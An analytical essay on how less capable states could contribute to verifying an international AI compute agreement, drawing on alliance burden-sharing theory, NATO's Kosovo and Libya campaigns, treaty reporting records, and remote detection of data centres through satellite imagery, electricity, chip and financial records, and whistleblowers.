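Suppose a large state values the *q*th unit of defense at 20 − *q*, a small state values it at half as much, and each unit costs 8. Alone, the large state would buy 12 units and the small one 4. If they ally, the large state still buys 12. Another unit is then worth only 4 to the small state, so it buys none and gets a third of the total benefit for free. Together they would do best with about 14.7 units, but neither has a reason to buy the rest.

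Defence burdens in real alliances are less lopsided than simple free-riding would imply. A small state that receives free protection is in effect richer, and may spend some of the saving on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser also expect small members to contribute more in an all-out war, or when their forces serve a purpose of their own. Portugal was fighting to keep Angola in 1964 and spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, the second-largest share in NATO after the United States, which spent 9.0%.

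The evidence broadly supports the theory, though it comes from small samples. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be an exact match. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, larger economies also came closer to paying their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. But for NATO's shared depots and pipelines, which members funded by fixed percentages, smaller economies gave a larger share of their income (the correlation was −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser attribute this to the fixed percentages, but they acknowledge that many small members had another reason to pay, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

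A cost-sharing formula would also help in the numerical example. If the small state pays a third of the cost of each unit and the large state pays two thirds, both want 14.7 units. The small state would still refuse to split the whole cost this way, because it already gets 12 units free. Both states gain if the formula covers only the units after the twelfth. A fund for AI verification might therefore be easier to agree on if it paid for work that the frontier states would not otherwise do.

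A published finding that a data centre holds undeclared chips is also a public good, since every party to an agreement can use it. The theory predicts that the states that value such findings most will pay most for them, and these may not be the states with the most compute. The United States and China would each have good reason to pay for monitoring the other. But relying on another state's monitoring is riskier than relying on its army. Kenya could not rely on Chinese reports about American data centres as Belgium could rely on American troops, because China might keep its findings secret or exaggerate them.

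This gives less capable states a self-interested reason to pay for some of their own monitoring. Looking back on the article, Zeckhauser adds that a large member can press small ones to contribute, and that appeals to fairness work better when the sums are small. Verification would probably cost far less than an army, so an appeal to fairness might succeed.

### What the allies contributed in Kosovo and Libya

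Total spending is a poor guide to whether a coalition could work without its strongest member, but two NATO air campaigns give a better idea. In 1999 the alliance bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the ethnic cleansing of Albanians in Kosovo. *European Contributions to Operation Allied Force* (Peters, Johnson and colleagues, 2001) reports that all 19 members supported the operation and 13 sent aircraft. In 2011 a coalition of NATO members and partners spent about seven months attacking the forces of the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, who was fighting a rebellion. *The Air War in Libya* (Greenleaf, 2013) describes how the United States led this campaign for less than two weeks before moving to a supporting role. *Precision and Purpose* (Mueller, 2015) gives comparable totals for Libya.

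The American share of sorties (flights by individual aircraft) in Kosovo is uncertain. Peters and colleagues count more than 29,000 American sorties, including 11,480 transport flights, but NATO's total of 38,004 leaves out transport flights outside the theatre. Subtracting all American transport flights leaves about 17,500 sorties, or 46% of NATO's total. The true share was probably higher, because this also subtracts any American transport flights within the theatre.

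| | Kosovo, 1999 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **All sorties** | 38,004 | About 26,300 |
| **American share of sorties** | At least 46% | 25 to 27% |
| **Other large contributors** | France, Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Germany: together about 19% of sorties | Britain: about 11% of sorties |
| **Precision weapons** | Only American, British and French aircraft could deliver them, and the United States delivered the most | Every bomb and missile was precision-guided; some allies ran short |
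| **Refuelling in the air** | United States: over 90% | United States: 80% |
| **Intelligence and reconnaissance** | United States: the largest share of intelligence assets; France: about 21% of reconnaissance missions | United States: 80% of missions; Britain and France: most of the rest |
| **Sources** | Peters and colleagues | Greenleaf; Mueller; for Britain's sorties, the RAF study by Ritchie |

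The allies flew about three quarters of the sorties over Libya, and Mueller thinks no war involving the United States since 1945 had depended so much on other countries' air power. Yet the allies relied on American tankers almost as much as they had in 1999. Libya is large and had few suitable airfields nearby, so nearly every aircraft had to refuel in flight. Greenleaf, an American air force officer, concludes that the Europeans would have found it very difficult to succeed without American support. NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said the Europeans lacked essential capabilities.

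Sortie counts give a tanker flight the same weight as a patrol by a fighter that faces little threat. Fighter patrols made up about 16% of sorties in the Kosovo campaign, and Europeans flew most of them, even though the Yugoslav air force was no longer a significant threat after the first week. Peters and colleagues explain that many European aircraft could not bomb accurately, or fly at night or in bad weather. Patrolling gave European governments a visible part in the war and probably discouraged a surprise attack on Italy.

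Some allies flew a small share of the sorties but still made important contributions. German and Italian crews flew 8% of the missions against Yugoslav air defences but fired over 35% of the weapons used in them. Italy also provided air bases close to the fighting. In an AI agreement, a state might similarly offer a useful location or one very good laboratory instead of contributing a little in every area.

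Costs are harder to compare than numbers of flights. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO Burdensharing and Kosovo* notes that each country paid for its own forces and that no single source gives consistent figures. European governments intended to lead the peacekeeping and reconstruction afterwards, which was likely to cost billions of dollars. Counting costs only up to the end of the bombing would have left out much of their contribution.

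Kosovo fits Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction fairly well, but Libya fits it only partly. The American defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that Libya was not a vital interest of the United States, so a theory based on how much each state values the outcome would predict a smaller American effort. Fewer than half of NATO's members took part, which also looks like free riding. But Norway flew 17% of the strike missions with just six aircraft, and Greenleaf reports that Denmark and Belgium also did far more than the size of their air forces would suggest. Political will can evidently make up for small size, at least for a few months.

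Some countries in the NATO-led campaign in Libya in 2011 struggled to sustain their part in it. By early June, less than three months in, several were reportedly running out of weapons, and the United States had to resupply them. Norway cited the burden on its forces and withdrew on 1 August, three months before the operation ended. A frontier AI agreement would need monitoring for years, so a small budget that a government renews reliably may be more useful than a more capable team that disbands after an election.

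An AI inspectorate could depend on a powerful state much as the coalition over Libya depended on American tankers. Even if it employed people from fifty less capable states, it could still need American satellite images, or access to models that only American and Chinese companies can grant. The United States wanted the Libya operation to succeed, but the state supplying an AI inspectorate might be the one under investigation.

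### Governments that limit their own forces

Each NATO government also kept some control over the coalition's actions in Kosovo. During the first weeks, NATO's council and every member state had to approve each target. The alliance began with 51 approved targets. Peters and colleagues cite Pentagon estimates that more than 80% of the targets struck in the first four weeks had been attacked before. The main reason for the repeat strikes was the shortage of approved targets, though some targets did need to be hit again.

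France used its veto most often. It opposed attacks on bridges in Belgrade and on the power grid, perhaps out of concern for civilians. The Netherlands objected to bombing the presidential palace because a Rembrandt hung on the first floor. After a few weeks the council stopped reviewing individual targets, but national reviews continued. Wesley Clark, the American general in command, later recalled pilots turning back mid-flight because a government's lawyers had raised a problem.

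Unanimity quickly gets harder to reach as members join. If each of 19 governments independently approved 95% of proposals, only 38% of proposals would pass. Real governments often object to the same things, so the actual figure would probably be higher. Still, a verification body that needed unanimous consent to publish a finding could leave a lot of good evidence unpublished, making punishment less likely.

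The vetoes served a purpose, however, because several governments faced strong opposition at home and a faster coalition might have had far fewer members. Peters and colleagues judge that the gradual approach was probably the only viable one, given the limited agreement on using force.

In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman study national caveats, the limits a government places on its own troops within a coalition, such as where they may go or whether they may attack. Germany kept most of its troops in the north of Afghanistan, away from the heaviest fighting in the south. Auerswald and Saideman trace much of the variation between countries to domestic politics. Commanders tended to have more freedom where a president or the leader of a single-party government controlled the deployment than where several governing parties had to agree.

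Inspectors could face similar restrictions. A government might let its experts count chips but forbid them to say whether the count broke the agreement, or keep them away from a data centre owned by an ally's company. Such caveats would be easy to miss, because a list of contributing states would show only which states had sent experts. States could declare the caveats in advance, so that an inspectorate would not discover during an inspection that some of its team could not take part.

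Command arrangements also affect how well unequal partners work together. In *Organizing for Performance* (2020), Rosella Cappella Zielinski and Ryan Grauer study land battles since 1900 and argue that a coalition fights well when its command structure suits the resources each partner brings and discourages partners from leaving the work to others. Their main cases are British and French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second, so the findings need some adapting to apply to AI inspection. For an army, the natural solution is often to give the largest contributor the most authority. An AI inspectorate can't safely do that if its largest contributor is also a frontier state, because the inspected party would then direct the inspection.

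### Sharing data across a gap in technology

During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States did not trust its allies with all of its flight plans. Commanders kept one list of daily flights for all of NATO and another, covering stealth aircraft and cruise missiles, that only Americans could see. American planes sometimes appeared on NATO radar screens without warning. Some allied aircraft also lacked secure radios, so controllers had to send orders that Yugoslav forces could overhear, which sometimes gave targets time to hide.

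Twelve years later, American forces planned the start of the Libyan campaign on a secret network that NATO could not use. A system designed to bridge the gap had existed since the late 1980s, but the American command in charge did not have it. Sweden, which Greenleaf describes as neutral and which was not yet a NATO member, started flying over Libya on 7 April 2011. According to the chronology in *Precision and Purpose*, it did not get approval to connect its systems fully with NATO's until 30 May.

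The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg expects AI to make such problems worse. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that military AI needs large amounts of data that allies may be reluctant to share, and that armed forces adopting AI at different speeds may end up with incompatible systems. AI may also leave leaders less time to react, while allied governments still have to consult one another before they act. Rivals could use AI to spread false information and make allies distrust one another. Common standards, data agreements and joint exercises would reduce these difficulties. His argument is a forecast about military operations rather than treaties, but Kosovo and Libya show that the first two problems can arise without AI.

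American officials withheld information in 1999 because they feared leaks, and a frontier state asked to share compute records for AI verification would have much the same worry. Incompatible systems should be a smaller problem for verification than for a pilot looking for a moving target. Negotiators can write a common format for chip declarations into a treaty, and an office that can't open a file has time to ask for another copy.

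Speed matters less for verification than for air defence, but it still matters. Suppose that a prohibited training run takes 100 days and a monitor finds it on day 40. Governments then have 60 days to stop it. If they take 70 days to agree on what the monitor found, the run will end before they act. A disputed count of stored chips is less urgent, since most of the chips will probably still be there when the dispute ends.

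### Who does the routine work of a treaty

Military coalitions show how states behave in a crisis. Most of the work of a treaty is duller, and many governments leave it undone.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its parties have promised to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. For most of that time, well under half filed a report each year, and the share reached roughly half only in the 2020s. Officials must collect information for the report from several ministries and laboratories, and a small health ministry may have more urgent work.

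More states have reported under Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It asked every state to report on its laws and controls, and all but a handful of UN members have done so at least once. This standard is easier to meet than an annual return, since a single report from many years ago counts. The resolution also carries the Security Council's authority, and a committee follows up with states that have not reported.

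Laboratory work has the fewest participants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples from suspected attacks to designated national laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests. Only a small minority of OPCW members have a designated laboratory, and most of these laboratories are in Europe, Asia and North America. Africa and Latin America have had very few.

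Every state that has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is entitled to data from the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, but its national data centre needs trained analysts and a reliable connection to use the data. The treaty's organisation therefore runs training courses and gives equipment to centres in poorer countries.

Participation seems to fall as the work becomes more demanding. Almost every state can write one report, about half send a return each year, and few maintain a laboratory that meets an international standard. The comparison is rough, because the treaties also differ in legal force and in how much states care about them, but it gives some idea of what to expect from an AI agreement. Kenya could probably declare its large data centres once, but might need help to keep the declaration current. Relatively few of the less capable states are likely to maintain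 a team that can check the size of a training run.

Even when chemical laboratories are concentrated in a few countries, a government without one can still use their work by comparing the results of two laboratories in different countries. It has to trust that the laboratories did not coordinate their answers, so their spread across rival political groups may matter as much as their number.

Whether a state submits a complete declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention is weak evidence of whether it is complying with the treaty. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange of declarations in the late 1980s while running an enormous secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Many states with no such programme submitted nothing.

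### Lack of capacity and lack of will

Scholars disagree about how to interpret incomplete participation. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. They often fail because of unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change how a country works. Because sanctions are expensive and states rarely use them consistently, Chayes and Chayes prefer what became known as the managerial approach: clarifying the rules, making states' behaviour visible, settling disputes and helping governments that can't meet their obligations.

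George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may just mean that treaties require very little. They call an agreement deep if states behave very differently under it than they would without it. Members usually have more to gain by cheating on a deep agreement, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

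Suppose that a punished violator always loses 40. Under the earlier condition for deterrence, if cheating on a shallow treaty brings a gain of 1, the combined chance of detection and punishment has to be only about 2.4% to deter it. If cheating on a deep treaty brings a gain of 40, the chance has to be 50%. Perfect compliance with the shallow treaty would therefore be almost no evidence about whether states would comply with the deep one.

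This reply is hard to disprove because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, and a critic can always call a treaty shallow after seeing that states obeyed it. Chayes and Chayes face a similar problem with motives, since a government that doesn't want to comply can claim poverty or confusion. Offering help is a partial test. If a state accepts money and training and then files its required reports, capacity was probably the problem. More training is unlikely to change the mind of a state that keeps finding reasons to refuse visitors.

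Both accounts could be right about different parties to an AI agreement. When a less capable state fails to declare a data centre, the most likely explanation may be that no official has the job of counting chips. A frontier state that hides a very large training run could not plausibly blame a shortage of engineers. The US and Chinese governments still need some capacity to supervise their companies, but technical assistance will not help once a government has chosen to cheat.

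An AI agreement could have a high compliance rate without restraining the states with the most advanced AI. If 150 less capable states filed perfect declarations and one frontier state hid a prohibited training run, more than 99% of the 151 governments would be in compliance. The reporting rate would mostly measure how well the assistance programme was working.

### Work that states can divide

Air strikes need many kinds of support at the same time. Bombers over Yugoslavia might depend on tankers, jamming aircraft, radar planes and fighters, and the failure of any one of these could stop the mission. If a mission needs five contributions and each is available 90% of the time, all five will be available together only 59% of the time, assuming independent failures.

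States can often check a declaration separately. If five states independently examine the evidence about a hidden data centre, and each has a 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. Weak monitors can be quite effective together if they make different mistakes. The benefit is much smaller if all five buy the same satellite image and use the same software, because they are then likely to miss the same things.

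More monitors also produce more false alarms. If each of the five wrongly accuses a compliant state 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 23%. If the group acted only when at least two members agreed, then on the same assumptions it would catch about 81% of violations and falsely accuse a compliant state just over 2% of the time. A small government would also not have to accuse a frontier state alone.

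Much of the work of analysing images and records can be delayed. A state with two analysts can check one region this year and another next year, and a second state can review the same records later. If a state stops analysing images, its partners can still examine the archive, whereas nobody could use Norway's aircraft for missions in September after they left the Libyan campaign. Poorer states can also learn gradually, starting with declarations about their own territory before attempting harder tasks.

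Some verification, however, resembles combat in requiring fast, coordinated action. Inspectors may need to reach a data centre while the suspicious computation is still running, with the right equipment and all the necessary permissions. If they find a prohibited run near completion, their governments will have to share the evidence, agree on what it means and respond within weeks. A missing visa, a national caveat or one government's veto could then do as much damage as a missing tanker in a military operation.

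## Detecting data centres and training runs from outside

Someone has to find possible data centres before inspectors can visit them. A state can do some of this without the permission of the state it is watching, using methods that diplomats call national technical means. The phrase comes from the Soviet-American arms treaties of the 1970s, when it mainly meant spy satellites that few other countries could afford.

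*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five national technical means for monitoring AI: remote sensing from satellites or aircraft, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Governments' access to these varies widely. Almost any government can buy satellite images, but very few can obtain the electricity records of a Chinese province.

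### Satellite and thermal imagery

Much of the public evidence on what satellite images can show comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. Its map covers 99 AI data centres, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of electrical capacity for computing equipment.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify AI data centres. They usually hear of a site from a company announcement, a news story or another database. They look for cleared land in free, low-resolution images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, then buy sharper ones from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The combination of these features is distinctive, although any one of them could belong to another kind of site.

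The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the computer, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. The number of chips is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{n \cdot k}{h \cdot w}$$

where *n* is the number of cooling units, *k* is the heat each can remove, *h* allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, and *w* is the power that one chip draws together with its share of the other equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Most results are less exact. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and it tuned the model on some of the data it uses to report the model's accuracy. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers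 for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a site in Inner Mongolia. Analysts noticed smears of colour over some of the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. They also saw water vapour above the towers and cars that had appeared outside one of the buildings. They estimated that by August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts of power for computing and could match the performance of about 81,000 H100s. No image showed the chips, so the analysts inferred the models from what Huawei had available at the time.

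Seven high-resolution images and some public documents revealed a lot about the site, but Huawei was not hiding it. Construction began after an official ceremony, and a local government later announced that another building had completed its paperwork. A government that meant to break a treaty would presumably avoid such publicity.

Epoch AI estimates that its map of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The map omits many sites below 100 megawatts. Coverage is best in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. An outsider relying on public evidence can therefore monitor American companies more closely than Chinese ones, which would be a problem for a treaty meant to bind both.

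Thermal images could help identify data centres in buildings that look ordinary. Wasil and colleagues think the heat from a large data centre would be hard to mask, though they acknowledge that an operator might put the site underground or release the heat into a large body of water. The free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres wide, so a building with 2,000 square metres of floor area, enough for 10,000 H100s, would fill only a fifth of one pixel. Sharper thermal images exist, but fewer companies sell them. Aircraft and drones can get closer, but the monitored state can refuse them entry to its airspace.

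A less capable state can buy ordinary satellite imagery without an ally's help, and if a non-profit can afford it, most foreign ministries can too. Skilled analysts may be harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies. Organisations other than the great powers' intelligence agencies have done similar work. Wasil and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections, and the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

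### How small a site can escape notice

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine the size below which each detection method stops working. They put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Large cooling towers make a data centre in a small building easier to spot, because only 3% of American commercial buildings with a floor area of 18,500 square metres or less have one. But these towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings.

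The table combines their description with the time a site would need to complete a training run, again assuming 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, at 40% of peak.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see from above | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large complex with extensive cooling | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 290 days |
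| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 79 years |

Satellites could therefore support a training limit of 10^26 FLOP reasonably well, because a single site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year or longer to exceed it. They could not support the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which a 1,000-chip site that looks like a hotel could exceed within a month. The draft also caps unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times below the size at which satellites would notice a site.

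The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it comes largely from one open-source program for recognising data centres in satellite images. In the available sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below, but only four sites were below. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. They think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

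Better chips will also make satellites less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After five years at that rate, a 1-megawatt site could do roughly what a 10-megawatt site does today.

### Electricity use

A monitor can look for the equipment that supplies a data centre with electricity or measure how much electricity the centre uses. Satellites can help find the equipment. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images already show the transmission lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data centre. They think it unlikely that any large data centre currently runs on buried lines.

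Measuring consumption requires records from the utility. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But demand is also steady at cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, some of them as large as the biggest AI data centres of two years ago. A developer could also build beside a power station and take electricity before it reaches the public grid.

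Even an accurate power reading gives only a rough idea of the computing done. Epoch AI says the data centres on its map typically average 60 to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Wasil and colleagues think measurements this coarse may reveal only large violations. Small sites are also hard to pick out. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes.

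Less capable states are well placed to use electricity records at home but not abroad. Malaysia can ask its own utilities about the foreign-owned data centres in Johor, which would be valuable if an American or Chinese developer rented chips there to avoid a limit. Malaysia would need a spy, either its own or an ally's, to get records from the grid operator in Inner Mongolia. Scher and colleagues think an ally would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

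### Chip sales, customs records and money

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, to tracking data centres. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so someone who inspected every large data centre would mostly find computers that aren't designed for AI.

Public records already account for most of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

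The bound is not very reassuring, because a million chips with the performance of an H100 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary companies that nobody has asked, but the records aren't enough to prove it. The totals are also estimates. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI built its sales figures from financial reports and analysts' estimates. And a record of who bought a chip may not show where it is now.

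Customs data can show where chips went. A sudden rise in imports, well beyond what a country's declared data centres need, would be suspicious. Any government can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, but international customs codes group AI chips with many other electronics. Customs records also miss chips that never cross a border, such as those Huawei makes and uses in China, and smuggled chips don't appear under their real description. The method therefore works best for countries that import most of their chips, and is poorly suited to a treaty with China.

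A few less capable states have much better data than the rest. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Singapore can question their own manufacturers, equipment suppliers and traders, and could require them to report unusual orders. They could also check what happens to a shipment afterwards. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme, Blue Lantern, in which officials check arms exports before licensing, before shipping and after delivery. Kenya has no chip exporters to question and would have to rely on published statistics or records that supplier states chose to share.

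These records are of limited use even to frontier states. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless sellers of chips and cloud services identify their customers. A less capable state would probably need that information too.

Financial intelligence involves looking for payments for the hardware. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, which implies roughly $380 million for a 10-megawatt site. Payments of that size usually pass through banks, and many countries already require banks to report suspicious ones. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's report to the US authorities that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But shell companies can hide the real buyer, and legitimate cloud companies routinely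 make large payments to chip suppliers.

A less capable state can order its own banks to report such payments and exchange findings with financial investigators abroad. This might catch a private developer using foreign money, but it would be much less useful against a frontier state that paid a domestic chip maker through a domestic bank.

### Whistleblowers

An insider can reveal what the computers were doing and whether anyone meant to break the rules, which satellite images can't show. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore include whistleblowers among the six methods that could each verify compliance alone if fully developed. They rate satellite images as only a supplement, because a determined state could get round them.

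Training a frontier model has involved many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. But a state planning a violation would choose loyal people, watch them and tell most of them very little. With 30 people and a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one report drops to about 3%. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of engineers a developer needs. Developers already use AI for a growing share of their own research and programming.

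Rewards might persuade more people to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people shared $83 million after reporting misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. A government could offer similar sums, along with asylum, to an engineer from another country. But Baker and colleagues warn that a whistleblower programme works best when the monitored state cooperates, for example by letting outsiders hold regular private interviews with employees. Without that cooperation, a whistleblower has to find a safe way to make contact.

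Insiders can also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his account to argue for war, although its own officers had hardly any direct access to him. He later admitted he had made it up. A small state that received a single report of a secret training run would need a way to check it before accusing anyone.

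Whistleblowing is still one of the more promising methods for less capable states because it depends more on trust than on technology. A Chinese engineer might rather approach Singapore or Switzerland than the United States, and an American engineer might not want to talk to Beijing. Protecting the whistleblower would take money, competent security services and a willingness to annoy a powerful government.

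### What runs inside, and where

Spinning cooling fans show that a data centre's chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for users. Epoch AI often does not know who uses a data centre, let alone for what, because developers rent space from cloud companies under secret contracts.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise say that a state's unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of another country's investment in compute and electricity, but are of limited use for checking rules about computations. An outside observer can therefore help check compliance with a rule that every large data centre must be declared. For a rule on how much training takes place there, the observer can suggest where to send inspectors but usually can't establish whether the rule has been broken.

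Training spread over several sites makes both tasks harder. The chips once had to be in one building because they needed to exchange intermediate results, but researchers have found ways to exchange less data or do so less often. Google has trained a Gemini model across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider dividing a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They argue that a government could easily afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which is below the limit for detection by satellite.

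It is uncertain how well spreading training across smaller data centres would work for the largest models. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it will cause only minimal losses, to test whether their proposals survive a pessimistic case. MIRI's *Summary* points out that monitoring only the largest data centres would give cheaters a reason to spread out.

Using more sites also creates more chances to get caught. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, a monitor would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, since the same government would probably hide all 20 in similar ways. Finding one undeclared site would prove a violation if the treaty required states to declare every site of that size. If the treaty limited only training runs, the monitor would still have to show that the site's 5,000 chips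 were working with 95,000 others. States that rely on outside observation would therefore do better with a treaty that requires sites to be declared.

### How signals combine

Wasil and colleagues compare a set of monitoring methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice is covered by the next. Suppose that each of the five methods catches 30% of violations and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

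$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

This would be enough in the earlier example where one detection in four led to punishment and the monitor had to catch at least 80% of violations.

Combining methods helps less when they share a source, as when states all buy the same satellite image. If all five methods rest on one ally's data, the chance of detection can stay near 30%. More realistically, a state would probably depend on the ally for some methods and run others itself. If three depend on the ally and always succeed or fail together, and the state runs the other two, it has in effect three independent methods and about a 66% chance of detection. If the ally stops helping, the state's own two methods still give it a 51% chance, whereas a state that relied on the ally for all five would have no methods left.

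Hiding from one method can sometimes expose a violator to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would be invisible to satellites. Building it might require hiring one of the few companies with the expertise, whose employees would be potential whistleblowers. Such interactions could make the methods more effective together than a calculation that assumes they are independent implies.

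False alarms are harder to reduce. Imagine 1,000 sites, of which 5 are breaking the rules, and a method that catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. It produces

$$5 \times 0.8 = 4 \ \text{true alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 995 \times 0.05 \approx 50 \ \text{false ones}$$

Only about 7% of the flagged sites are violators, even though the method sounds fairly accurate. The number of sites is realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With 20,000 sites and the same 5 violators, the method would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

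If a second method with the same accuracy and independent errors examines the 54 flagged sites, about 3.2 violators and 2.5 innocent sites remain flagged. More than half of the accusations would then be right, but the two methods together would catch only 64% of violators. The errors may not be independent, though, because a cryptocurrency mine could cause false positives in both heat and electricity checks for the same reason. After a thermal image, sales records or an employee's account would therefore be a better second check than an electricity bill.

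This false alarm rate is a reason to follow up an alarm from outside with a question or an on-site check before accusing anyone. A small government that publicly accused the owners of all 54 sites would be wrong about 50 of them, and few people would take its next accusation seriously.

### The suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine

An ally can quickly stop sharing information, as Ukraine found in March 2025. After an argument between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House on 28 February, the United States stopped its military aid and then its intelligence sharing, as CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed on 5 March. Two days later the satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that distributes commercial satellite images. The United States agreed to resume aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, after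 talks in Saudi Arabia at which Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

The suspension lasted about a week. Russian forces made rapid gains in the Kursk region at around the same time, but their offensive had begun earlier, so the effect of the missing intelligence is unclear. The episode is better evidence about access than about battlefield effects. Ukraine lost the images because of a dispute over how to end the war, not because it had misused them. It lost images taken by a private company because it received them through an American government account.

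Buying directly from the company would have avoided that account, but not American influence. The United States licenses its commercial imaging satellites and can restrict what their operators collect or sell. Maxar's imagery business has since become Vantor, which supplies Epoch AI. Epoch AI's suppliers also include Airbus, a European company.

Ukraine had alternatives. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE, and France said during the suspension that it was still sharing its own intelligence. These sources could not replace everything the United States provided, particularly in a war where targets move within minutes. Monitoring construction is less urgent because a data centre takes many months to build. A state that lost access for a week would probably miss very little.

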